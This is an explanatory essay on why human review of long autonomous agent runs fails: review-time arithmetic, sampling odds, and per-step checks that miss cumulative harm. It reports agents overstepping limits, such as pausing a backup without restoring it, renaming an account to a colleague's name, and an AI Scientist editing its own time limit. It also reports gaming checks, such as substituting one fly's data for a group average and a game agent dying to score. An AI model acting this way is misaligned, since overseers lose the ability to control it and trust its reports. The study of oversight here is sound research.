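# Why human review breaks down on long runs by autonomous AI agents

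## What reviewing an agent's work involves

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools in a loop to pursue a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent takes an instruction and then repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and reads the result, until the goal seems met or something stops it. Some agents run commands and edit files; others search the web, fill in forms or send messages. They can now work for hours with nobody present. Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that builders and policymakers mostly rely on the user to catch what goes wrong. It is not obvious that users can do this reliably.

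Suppose an engineer at an online shop notices one evening that the order page takes eight seconds to load. She tells a coding agent to find and fix the cause, then goes home. The agent reads the server's logs, times the database queries and finds one that searches a whole table to fetch a single order. It pauses the nightly backup, which is slowing down its measurements. It then adds an index so the database can find the order directly, runs the tests and restarts the service. In the morning she finds a three-line summary and a page that loads in half a second.

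Each thing the agent did that evening, such as running a command or editing a file, is an action, or step. The run is everything from her instruction to the moment the agent stopped. The trajectory is the full record of the run: the reasoning text the model wrote, the agent's actions, and the result of each. Usage varies. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls one attempt at a task an episode and separates the agent from its harness, the surrounding software that executes the tools, stores memory and retries after failures. Because several pieces of software are involved, a reviewer may have to collect the trajectory from several places before reading it.

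She could not have done the checking in advance. Ian Foster, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, gives the reason: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." An engineer can read and test a conventional program before anyone relies on it, because the rule that links each situation to a response already exists. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an agent works out its course of action during the run, so testers can examine only what generates it beforehand. A person could check the agent's work on the shop's server that evening only as it happened or afterwards.

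### Where a person can check

The engineer could have stayed at her desk and answered permission prompts, which ask a person to approve each action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A per-step check is any decision, by a person or a program, to allow or block a single action. Only this form of review can stop an action before it has any effect. But a person answering a prompt sees only the proposed action and what led up to it, and has to guess what will follow. A prompt to pause the backup during a measurement would have looked sensible to the engineer.

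A user who must approve every file write and command also cannot start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that auto mode would become the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, after users had already been approving nearly every prompt they saw.

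A reviewer can also watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. She sees actions in sequence, which a single prompt does not offer, and can prevent later actions, though not the one that alerted her. According to Passi and Singh, watching is hard because there is as much to read as there would be afterwards, and plans change and the agent keeps working while she reads. A cue that she can take in at a glance helps. A researcher in the laboratory they visited, who was testing agents on video of walking fruit flies, plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in opposite phase, something earlier in the analysis had to be wrong. But the plot could look fine even when every label was off by one video frame, an error that arises when an agent moves data between a programming language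 that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

Someone also has to be there to watch. An agent that runs continuously acts between human observations, as Foster puts it, and by the time someone notices a problem, the choices that caused it may have been made much earlier. The shop's engineer was asleep at home and could only review the run after it ended.

Outcome review judges only what the run delivered, such as whether the page loads quickly, the tests pass, and the code change looks reasonable. Trajectory review judges the whole record of how the run reached its result and what else it changed. In the engineer's case, trajectory review would show that the agent paused the backup and never turned it back on, which she would have no reason to suspect from a fast order page.

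Passi and Singh report a real case from the same laboratory. The task was to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a small light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, so the run passed. When the researchers read through the agent's work, they found that it had used the speeds of a single fly, which happened to be close to the group's average, in place of the whole group's. On other data, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. The company Sakana AI found a similar problem while testing its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Someone who saw only the finished experiment would have had no reason to ask about the limit.

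Review after a run can't prevent what the agent has already done. The engineer can turn the backup on again and reject the code change, but if the agent had emailed customers, she could only apologise. She also can't avoid the reading by asking the agent to explain its work. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They also discuss "steering", which means setting limits before the run starts, such as which folders an agent may touch or how much money it may spend. Steering reduces what can go wrong, and so what a reviewer must look for, but it happens before there is any work to review.

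### Three lengths of a run

People call an agent's run "long" in at least three senses: the task would take a skilled person a long time, the agent runs for a long time by the clock, or the record contains many actions or words. Mixing up these senses causes a good deal of confusion.

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, introduced by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the human time, and took the task length at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's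 time horizon. In their examples, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and rewriting a financial testing tool to run about thirty times faster takes eight hours.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run on its own, as METR has had to clarify more than once, including on its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a person would write and rewrite. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much a task's length for a person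 can differ from an agent's running time. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, 99.9% of the stretches between the agent's starting and stopping lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions against converting one figure into the other, since METR tested models in an idealised setting and the usage data include people interrupting and agents pausing to ask questions. In the shop, the agent might have finished a job worth a day of the engineer's time before she had finished dinner, and the record would then have sat there until morning.

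The record of an agent's work can be much longer than its answer. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce the two names, and anyone auditing the work would have had to read a log of 7,230 words. Chen and colleagues use "long-horizon" for tasks that need many steps, and distinguish this from a model's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once. A harness can carry an agent through a very long task by summarising or discarding earlier material. A reviewer who reads the complete record may therefore see material that was no longer in the model's context when it acted.

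The clock time of a run matters most to someone watching it. For someone who reviews the work afterwards, the burden depends on how much there is to read and how hard it is to judge. The time a person would need to do the task is at best a rough guide to that difficulty. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. A long debugging job can't be shared out this way when each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before, and presumably the review of it can't be either.

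The review ratio is the number of hours of human review divided by the hours the task would take a skilled person. At a ratio of 0.1, a ten-hour task needs an hour of review, and at a ratio of 1, review takes as long as doing the task. The ratio depends heavily on who the skilled person is. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If a task takes a contractor twenty hours and a maintainer two, then two hours of review is a ratio of 0.1 measured against the contractor and 1 measured against the maintainer.

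A 50% horizon also means that half the attempts at tasks of that length fail, so someone has to identify the failures. Better agents may not reduce this work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) expects that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways and require more labour per intervention.

### Where review stops working

The worry about human attention is older than today's agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the name "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system when it is impractical for people to judge everything it does. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to base its reward on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so they use quicker signals, such as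 whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that pushes the mess under the rug scores well on both. The paper's main suggestion was to use detailed inspections for only a small fraction of the robot's attempts and have the robot learn which of the quicker signals predict their results.

That problem was about training, but the paper's discussion of safe exploration describes something close to the permission prompt. The agent would check risky actions with a person, and the objection is that it may take too many of them, or take them too fast, for anyone to judge.

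Later definitions focused less on cost and more on ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the difficulty as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. An organisation can keep up with frequent evaluation by adding reviewers, at least for a while, but extra hours may not help with complexity. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a fundamental limitation that people can judge hard tasks poorly even with perfect information and plenty of time. So review can fail because nobody has time to finish reading, or because the reader finishes and still can't tell whether the work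 is sound.

Researchers seldom specify when either failure begins. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that "at some point" an AI system will be intelligent enough that people cannot tell whether it is serving them or deceiving them. A safety plan that relies on people evaluating AI work is incomplete unless it states at what capability level the evaluation stops working and what replaces it.

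*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a published safety plan, says that expert human oversight will be too expensive to apply to every action of "very powerful future models", even if people can still judge any single action correctly. It argues that occasional expert checks should prevent harm in the average case but could miss rare and serious failures. It therefore assigns much of the work to cheaper AI judges, while acknowledging that they will be less accurate than expert oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. However, "very powerful" is too vague a threshold to test a model against.

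Moving from unaided to AI-assisted review means that an AI system reads the trajectory and blocks, flags or summarises for a person. In unaided review, no AI system selects, summarises or judges the material for the person. There is some reason to hope that assistance works. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could consult an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the same people or the assistant alone, though on tasks that human specialists could still do.

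It helps to determine in advance when human review will break down, because a failed review can look like a successful one. A reviewer who misses every fault submits the same clean report as one who had no faults to find. Knowing the point in advance also lets people test an AI judge before it replaces them. They can check its judgments only while they can still judge the work unaided, and after that they have to trust it on other grounds.

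Very different kinds of evidence bear on where that point lies. Theoretical arguments can show, given their assumptions, how the effort of review should grow with the length of the work. Annotated runs, in which researchers mark the steps where things went wrong, locate the faults but don't establish whether an ordinary reviewer would have found them. Experiments come closer to establishing this, especially those that measure how often reviewers catch seeded faults, which are known errors or dangerous actions planted in the material. Observations of deployed agents record what people do outside tests, and incident reports describe misses with real consequences, but only those that somebody eventually discovered. Tests of AI-assisted review measure the proposed replacement for unaided review, and forecasts try to estimate when it will be needed, using time horizons that have so far grown quickly.

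## Theory: how review time grows with the length of the work

Time horizons are measured in hours of skilled work, so applying them to review requires converting those hours into hours of checking. A model of review time can do this with little more than multiplication, but it needs measurements of how long checking takes, and few exist.

### Time per decision

The simplest model comes from work on agents that learn to play video games. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, let such an agent loose on three Atari games while a person watched and blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe". In Pong, this meant the paddle going close to the bottom of the screen. After about four and a half hours, a program trained to imitate the person's decisions took over. They estimated the cost in human time as

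*C* = *t* × *N*

where *t* is the average time the person takes to judge one observation and *N* is the number of observations. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds. The imitating program needed 120 examples of catastrophes, and the untrained agent attempted one in every 166 observations, so the watching took about four hours.

The agent then learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and its attempts to go there fell to about one in 100,000 observations. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. Similarly, faults in a coding agent's work should take longer to find as the agent improves, because the reviewer has to read more good work for each one.

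The same formula gives how long permission prompts take to review. Suppose, for illustration, that a run contains 2,000 actions and a person takes 20 seconds to approve each. Approving them all would take 11.1 hours. Runs do reach roughly this size. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents manage a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, which usually took five to ten hours, though some of those messages were tool replies, which would need no approval.

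The time per decision depends heavily on what the person has to decide. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) reused the formula for agents that had to avoid an obstacle, and put *t* at about 0.1 seconds because the person only had to watch for the obstacle. Saunders and colleagues kept *t* low by choosing only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert. The person watching needed no skill at the game and no memory of earlier play. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, since the decisive mistake often came hundreds of frames earlier.

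A reviewer of an agent's run rarely has it so easy, and a single constant no longer describes the work. It helps to divide the review time into three parts:

*T* = *T*(reading) + *T*(context) + *T*(testing)

Reading means going through the record. Context means working out what the agent knew at each point, what the instruction allowed and what state the system was in. Testing means checking the agent's claims against evidence other than its own account. The shop's engineer would read the log, find out whether anyone had agreed to pausing the backup, then time the page and check whether the backup was running.

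Reading time grows in proportion to the length of the record, and testing time in proportion to the number of claims. The time spent checking context could grow faster, because a late action may depend on any earlier one. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one pair of actions in every thousand needs comparing, and that each comparison also takes 20 seconds. A run of 200 actions has about 20,000 pairs, so comparisons add seven minutes to a little over an hour of approvals. A run of 2,000 actions has about two million pairs, so comparisons add about 11 hours to 11 hours of approvals. Ten times as many actions then take about eighteen times as long to review. If each action depends only on the few just before it, the time spent on context also grows in proportion to the length of the run, and the review ratio stays flat.

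### How long the record takes to read

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses a silent reading speed of 250 words a minute for college students, taken from earlier research. At that speed, a record of 200,000 characters, or roughly 33,000 words, takes about 2.2 hours to read. That speed is for continuous prose, and reviewers probably read a log full of file paths and error messages more slowly, although they can skip output they have already seen.

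*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also used 200,000 characters as the cut-off for records of failed runs by teams of agents. It excluded seven longer records on the ground that no human or model reads those in one pass. Six of the seven came from a collection of only 19. The cut-off therefore removed the records that were hardest to review from a study of long runs. It doesn't measure a limit of human reading, because it was a judgement call and the annotators were instances of the AI model Claude.

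Much of a long record may not need careful reading. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A reader could skim the waiting in a minute. Repeated failures can also turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the length of a record depends on how the run went as well as how much work the task required.

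Developers often report the size of a run in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but these totals can overstate how much text a reviewer would have to read. Most Vending-Bench runs consumed around 25 million tokens. Spread over 2,000 messages, that is 12,500 tokens per message, or several thousand words, which is more than an agent would plausibly write to order snacks and set prices. The total is probably this high because the software sent the model up to 30,000 tokens of history at every iteration, so the same text was counted many times.

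In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), where an agent matched classical texts with their translations, 85% of the 75 million tokens sent to the model were cache hits, meaning text that the provider had already processed in an earlier call. *The Agent Board* (2026) reports that runs on the benchmark Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench average 9.8 million tokens in 88.9 minutes, but that total may also include repeated text. A reviewer needs to read repeated text only once, so the relevant length is that of the record without the repetitions.

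### What checking has cost in practice

Two projects at OpenAI recorded how long people take to judge long pieces of work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise novels, using paid labellers who either wrote summaries or chose the better of two. For a short passage, a labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read the text, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. Including reading time, judging took about 4 minutes and writing took about 6.5, a review ratio of about 0.6.

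For a whole book, the reading took over 12 hours and writing the summary took a little over one. Someone judging the summary would still have to read the book and would save only most of the writing time, which puts the ratio above 0.9. Wu and colleagues did not calculate these ratios, and summarising is unusual because nearly all the effort is reading. Still, their timings show one way the ratio can rise with length. If the reviewer has to absorb the same material as the person who did the work, the time saved by not producing anything becomes relatively small.

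Reviewers can spread the reading time over several judgements of the same text. When labellers compared three pairs of summaries of the same passage, each comparison took 1.8 minutes, including its share of the reading time. A reviewer who already knows a project has a similar advantage.

Wu and colleagues made the problem manageable by having the model summarise short sections, then summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. A labeller judging a higher-level summary read only the summaries beneath it, and each such task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book. But the labeller was relying on the model's reading of the book, and the model's summaries often left out important details. Labellers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

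The second project is closer to the work of today's agents. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents reproduce the findings of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which they say takes an expert at least several days. Grading one attempt could take an expert tens of hours. Each paper had its own grading rubric, and the 20 rubrics contained 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. A typical criterion was whether the recorded scores showed that removing a certain component made the method worse. The team split the criteria until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. At the full 15 minutes each, 416 criteria would take 104 hours.

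The team also paid people who had doctorates in machine learning, or were studying for them, to attempt a few of the papers. After 48 hours, the best attempts had satisfied 41.4% of the weighted criteria on three papers. If "tens of hours" means 20 to 40, grading such an attempt takes very roughly 0.4 to 0.8 hours per hour of work. The 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended, and a manager would often accept a coarser verdict than a rubric gives. On the other hand, each rubric took an expert several full days to write, so the graders started with much of the context already worked out.

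In a lighter version of the benchmark, the grader judges whether the submitted code looks like a correct implementation without anyone running it. This cut the cost of grading with an AI model by about 85%. But scores on the lighter version correlated only weakly with scores on the full one, so looking at the code is a poor substitute for running it.

Nobody appears to have timed reviewers on agent runs of steadily increasing length, which is the most important evidence missing for the model. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) may come closest, with three user studies of people checking records of agents' work. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions reduced the time participants spent finding errors. Reviewers otherwise have to reconstruct this context themselves, so the result suggests that doing so takes a noticeable share of review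 time. It doesn't show how that share changes between a one-hour task and a sixteen-hour one.

### When the hours run out

Suppose agents complete *n* tasks a day, each worth *L* hours of skilled human work, and that *p* reviewers can each review carefully for *h* hours a day. With a review ratio of *r*, the reviewers fall behind when

*r* × *L* × *n* > *p* × *h*

If agents complete twenty 16-hour tasks a day and the ratio is 0.1, again for illustration, the review takes 32 hours. If a person can review carefully for six hours a day, that requires 5.3 reviewers. This still looks attractive, because the agents are doing the work of forty people on eight-hour days. With only five reviewers, however, the backlog would grow by two hours of review time every day. The table keeps the number of tasks at twenty and varies the other assumptions.

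| Length of each task | Reviewers needed at a ratio of 0.1 | Reviewers needed at a ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 16 hours | 5.3 | 26.7 |
| 64 hours | 21.3 | 106.7 |

To keep the same number of reviewers while tasks grow fourfold, the ratio would have to fall to a quarter of what it was.

A ratio of 0.1 is close to the scrutiny human-written code gets now. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research finding that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing colleagues' code. If they spent all their other hours writing code, the ratio would be 0.11 to 0.18, but they also do other work, so it must be somewhat higher. If agents multiplied a team's output by ten and the team kept reviewing as thoroughly, review would take 100 to 150% of the team's working hours.

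Monperrus concludes that people should leave the review of routine changes to other agents. His position paper presents no new data, and his conclusion depends on AI reviewers being good enough, which cannot be determined from the arithmetic. His premise that review capacity does not grow just because agents can produce more patches is harder to dispute, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same observation.

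*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the same asymmetry into an economic model. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing capital. The cost of verifying it is the human wage, multiplied by the time until feedback arrives and divided by human expertise. More computing capital lowers the first cost but not the second. People in the model must also gain part of their expertise through practice, so training new reviewers takes time they could have spent working. The model assumes all of this, and an economist who expected AI tools to make reviewers much faster would write the second formula differently.

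The mismatch is easy to underestimate because agents work so fast. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed. An agent working at that speed does about 8.5 hours of skilled human work in an hour, and at a ratio of 0.1, reviewing that work takes 51 minutes. An agent that never paused would need almost an hour of review for every hour it ran, including at night. The agents also took 96.4% fewer actions than the people did, which should leave reviewers less to read for the same amount of work.

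### Reviewing only part of the work

A reviewer can cut the review time from 11.1 hours to 1.1 by reading a random tenth of the 2,000 actions. If three of the actions are bad, and she could recognise each one without seeing the rest of the run, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. To raise that to 90%, she would have to read 54% of the run. If thirty actions were bad, reading a tenth would give her a 96% chance of seeing at least one. A small random sample is therefore useful for estimating how often an agent makes a common mistake, but it is likely to miss a rare one.

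The 27% figure is an overestimate. If the reviewer recognises a bad action only 80% of the time, it falls to 22%. The reviewer also spends some of the saved reading time working out what happened before each randomly chosen action. The calculation doesn't apply to harm that is visible only when several steps are read together. Reading every tenth run from start to finish preserves the context but leaves the other nine unread.

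Reviewers would do better to read the parts of the work where faults are likely. Saunders and colleagues suggested letting the person rest until the agent came near a dangerous part of the game. They also noted that this is difficult, because the program that decides when to call the person must either call them for every new kind of catastrophe or block it without their help.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, worked out what this kind of selection can save. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated how confident it was. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and the rest went to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

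*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*ₕ

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is how often those are right, and *a*ₕ is how often a case sent to a clinician ends up right.

Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, answering 72.8% and 72.5% of the questions correctly. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues set the thresholds with a safety margin of five percentage points. With the same margin, sending cases to clinicians at random would have meant reviewing a little under half of them for either system, so using stated confidence reduced the number of cases to review, by a good deal for Sonnet 5.

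However, no clinicians took part. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that human review would resolve 90% of cases correctly, so no arrangement in their study could exceed 90% reliability. Their headline figures are in cases, not hours. The cases an agent is unsure about probably also take longer to review, so 30% of the cases could take well over 30% of the time. This is also a mild form of AI-assisted review, because the agent's confidence determines which cases people see, and a confidently wrong answer never reaches them.

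### When checking is cheaper than doing

One objection is that checking work often takes far less effort than doing it. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that verifies every inference in a proof written in a formal language. It may need only minutes to check a proof that took a mathematician years to write. The human reviewer mainly has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, so the length of the proof hardly affects review time. For work like this, the review ratio can fall almost to zero as the work gets longer.

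*SWE-Marathon* (2026) consists of 20 programming tasks that would each take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, and its evaluation included 1,300 attempts. Even if every task took an expert only 40 hours, and people could review each attempt in a tenth of that time, the review would have taken 5,200 hours. Automated tests did most of the checking instead, and on some tasks an AI agent also operated the finished product to see whether the interface worked.

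The objection holds for some tasks, and the model has to allow for it. But somebody has to prepare the tests. Thirteen of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* were to reproduce an existing library or product, so testers could check the correct behaviour against the original. Most work that people give to agents has no such original. The benchmark could also use each task's tests for 65 attempts, whereas a company that needs a piece of work done once has to recover the whole cost of the tests from a single run.

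A more serious problem is that checking whether a result is correct doesn't reveal side effects. A proof can be valid even if the agent deleted a colleague's files to make room for it, and the shop's order page can load in half a second even if the backup isn't running. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers, report a related pattern in which a single pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

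PaperBench, for example, forbade agents to use the original authors' code, but an attempt that broke this rule could still have met the rubric's criteria. So Starace and colleagues had a program search the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, had people examine the hits, and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. This also took little effort, but only because they knew in advance which violation to look for.

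Much of the objection can still hold if the agent is isolated. If it works on a sealed machine and only a proof leaves that machine, there are few side effects, and checking the proof may be enough. But the shop's agent was useful because it could reach the live server. How much review a run needs therefore depends on what the agent could access, which can't be judged from the length of the task.

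### Hours without attention

The cost model counts every hour of review equally, however much the reviewer notices. In Road Runner, another of the games in *Trial without Error*, the imitating program at first failed badly. The agent discovered that it could score more by dying at the right moment, and found a way of dying that the program did not recognise. Saunders and Sastry had done the human oversight themselves, but when the team rechecked the 20,000 frames of training data, they found mistakes in the labels. Correcting the labels took twenty minutes, and retraining the program on them cut the rate of deaths by a factor of 20.

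The new display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* raises the same problem. Participants who used it found errors faster and reported more confidence, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A lower review ratio would reflect the time saved, but not the added confidence or the lack of improvement in accuracy. The model also gives the sixth hour of reading the same weight as the first, though the reviewer's attention may well have fallen by then.

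## Why checks on single steps miss harm done by a whole run

Approving 2,000 actions at 20 seconds each takes about 11 hours. Even that much review would not protect against harm that comes from how the actions combine. A reviewer can answer every approval prompt sensibly, given the information in it, and still approve a run that does serious damage.

### Two runs with the same prompts

Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies from one supplier. The agent may spend up to $1,000 a month and no more than $100 at a time. Before each payment, a reviewer gets a prompt with the supplier's name, the amount and the $100 limit. In March the agent makes eight payments of $90, totaling $720. In April it makes fifteen, totaling $1,350, and the twelfth takes the month's spending over $1,000.

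Every prompt in April is identical to every prompt in March, so any rule the reviewer follows will lead her to the same answer in both months. She can approve the payments and let the overspending through, or refuse them and stop the harmless purchases too.

Any per-step check bases each decision on the information available at that step, which might include the proposed action, the few actions before it and the user's instruction. If the check always gives the same answer to the same information, and the information at each step of a harmful run also occurs in some harmless run, then the check can't block the harmful run without also blocking at least one harmless run. A more expert reviewer or a more capable AI model would do no better, because nothing in that information distinguishes the two cases.

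The company could protect its budget by lowering the limit on each payment. If the agent can make at most 15 payments a month, a limit of $66 keeps the total within $1,000. If it can make 100, the limit has to fall to $10, which is too little for a toner cartridge. A strict enough per-step check can usually prevent this kind of harm, but it also blocks a lot of useful work.

The argument also depends on how little the reviewer can see. If the prompt showed the month's total so far, she would see in April that the agent had already spent $990, and she could refuse the twelfth payment. So the problem is the missing information, not deciding on one action at a time.

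Better approval prompts help less when the harm comes from something the agent fails to do. In the shop, the agent caused harm by never turning the backup back on, and reviewers get no prompt for an action the agent doesn't propose.

### How the harm builds up

Overspending is a case of accumulation, in which many acceptable actions of the same kind add up to too much. An agent could also send too many emails to one customer or gradually delete too many old files. Accumulation is the easiest of these problems to fix because a single number is enough to measure it.

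The scope of a run can also widen gradually. The shop's agent might read the server's logs, then the database's settings file, then use a password from that file to look through customer records, and finally change a setting on a second server. Each action is a small extension of the one before, so a reviewer who checks whether each action follows sensibly from the last may approve all four. She has a better chance of stopping the agent at the password if she compares each action with the original instruction. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, 36 involved drift, which they define as divergence from an explicit reference such as a goal, plan or policy.

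An early false belief is harder to catch, because the later actions can be reasonable given that belief. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command that should have moved it into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. Writing those pages would have been correct in the right folder, so a reviewer approving commands one at a time would have needed to know that the earlier command had failed to spot the mistake.

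The first error message in that run appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to add its finished pages to the repository. Symptoms that appear this late can mislead whoever investigates them. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent detected a problem but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong one. A person who joins a run when the first error appears has the same difficulty, and also hasn't seen the earlier steps.

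When several agents share the work, each one's actions reveal even less. Three purchasing agents could each stay below $400 and together spend nearly $1,200. In 10 of the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, a managing agent passed its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the team worked on a question nobody had asked. Someone checking any one member of the team could have found its work sensible. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment that introduced faults into the messages between agents over 29,000 executions, in which 21% of the failures gave no immediate sign.

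### The agent that became Alex Turner

Several of these problems occurred together in the run where an agent changed the name on its own account to that of Turner, the colleague it was supposed to ask about some code. The agent was meant to get Turner's answer, then copy the code and start a server. It had logged into the company's chat as an administrator, and it changed the name on the user administration page, a plausible place to look for a colleague. After the misdirected message and 81 turns of reporting that it was waiting, the run ended at 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the false name.

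A per-step check could have stopped the renaming. Wang and colleagues treat changes to the user directory as outside what the task authorised, and a rule against such changes would have blocked it. Whether a human reviewer would have blocked it depends on what the approval request said. A reviewer would probably have questioned a request to change the account's name to "Alex Turner", but might not have questioned a request to click "Save" on a settings page. To catch the misdirected message, a reviewer would have had to compare the name in the text with the recipient.

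The waiting is closer to the payments example. An agent that has asked a colleague a question and received no answer should report that it is waiting, at least for a while. Each of the 81 reports looked like one from a harmless run. They were wrong only because of the two actions that came before them and because there were so many. According to Wang and colleagues, two of the results returned to the agent showed what had gone wrong, but nothing in the run flagged either one.

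Rewinding the agent to an earlier point would not have fixed the account name, because the name was stored in the company's system. In a real company, colleagues could meanwhile have received messages that appeared to come from Turner. Wang and colleagues chose this run from a published collection as an illustration. It is not one of their 95, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

### Reading a sample of the steps

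The 27% chance of seeing at least one of three bad actions in a random tenth of a 2,000-action run assumes that the reviewer can recognise each one by itself. If the three actions reveal the harm only when she reads them together, she needs all three in her sample. The chance of that is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or once in a thousand runs. More generally, if she reads a share *q* of the steps at random and the harm involves *k* of them, the chance of seeing them all is about *q*ᵏ. To have a 90% chance of seeing all three, she would have to read about 97% of the run, compared with 54% when any one of them is enough.

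Even in the run where her sample happens to include all three actions, she would still have to notice that they belong together. The 200 actions in her sample contain about 1.3 million possible groups of three.

She could read 200 consecutive actions instead. That works better when the connected steps are close together, but she can't see them together if they are more than 200 actions apart. Harm that accumulates over many steps is easier to detect, because if she knows how many payments the agent made, she can estimate the total from a few of them.

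### What annotators found in failed runs

The distance between connected steps therefore matters, and three recent studies have annotated agents' runs closely enough to give a rough estimate of it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the fault that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared 67% of the run later. In a typical run of this kind, a reviewer would have to read about two-thirds of the record in one stretch to see both the fault and the symptom.

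Those figures are less dramatic than they look. They come from 88 runs in which teams of agents failed to answer research questions. Most of the runs were short, with a median of nine steps for the larger of the two systems, so the median distance was only 5.5 steps. Wang and colleagues also defined the symptom as the step at which the agents delivered the wrong output or the run ended, which means the symptom will nearly always come late.

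The AI model Claude annotated the runs using a written protocol, and no person repeated the annotation. The one outside check was a comparison with the human labels for the decisive mistake, which came with the runs. The starting point Claude marked was within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs, usually because the wrong assumption was already in the agents' plan before any agent acted on it.

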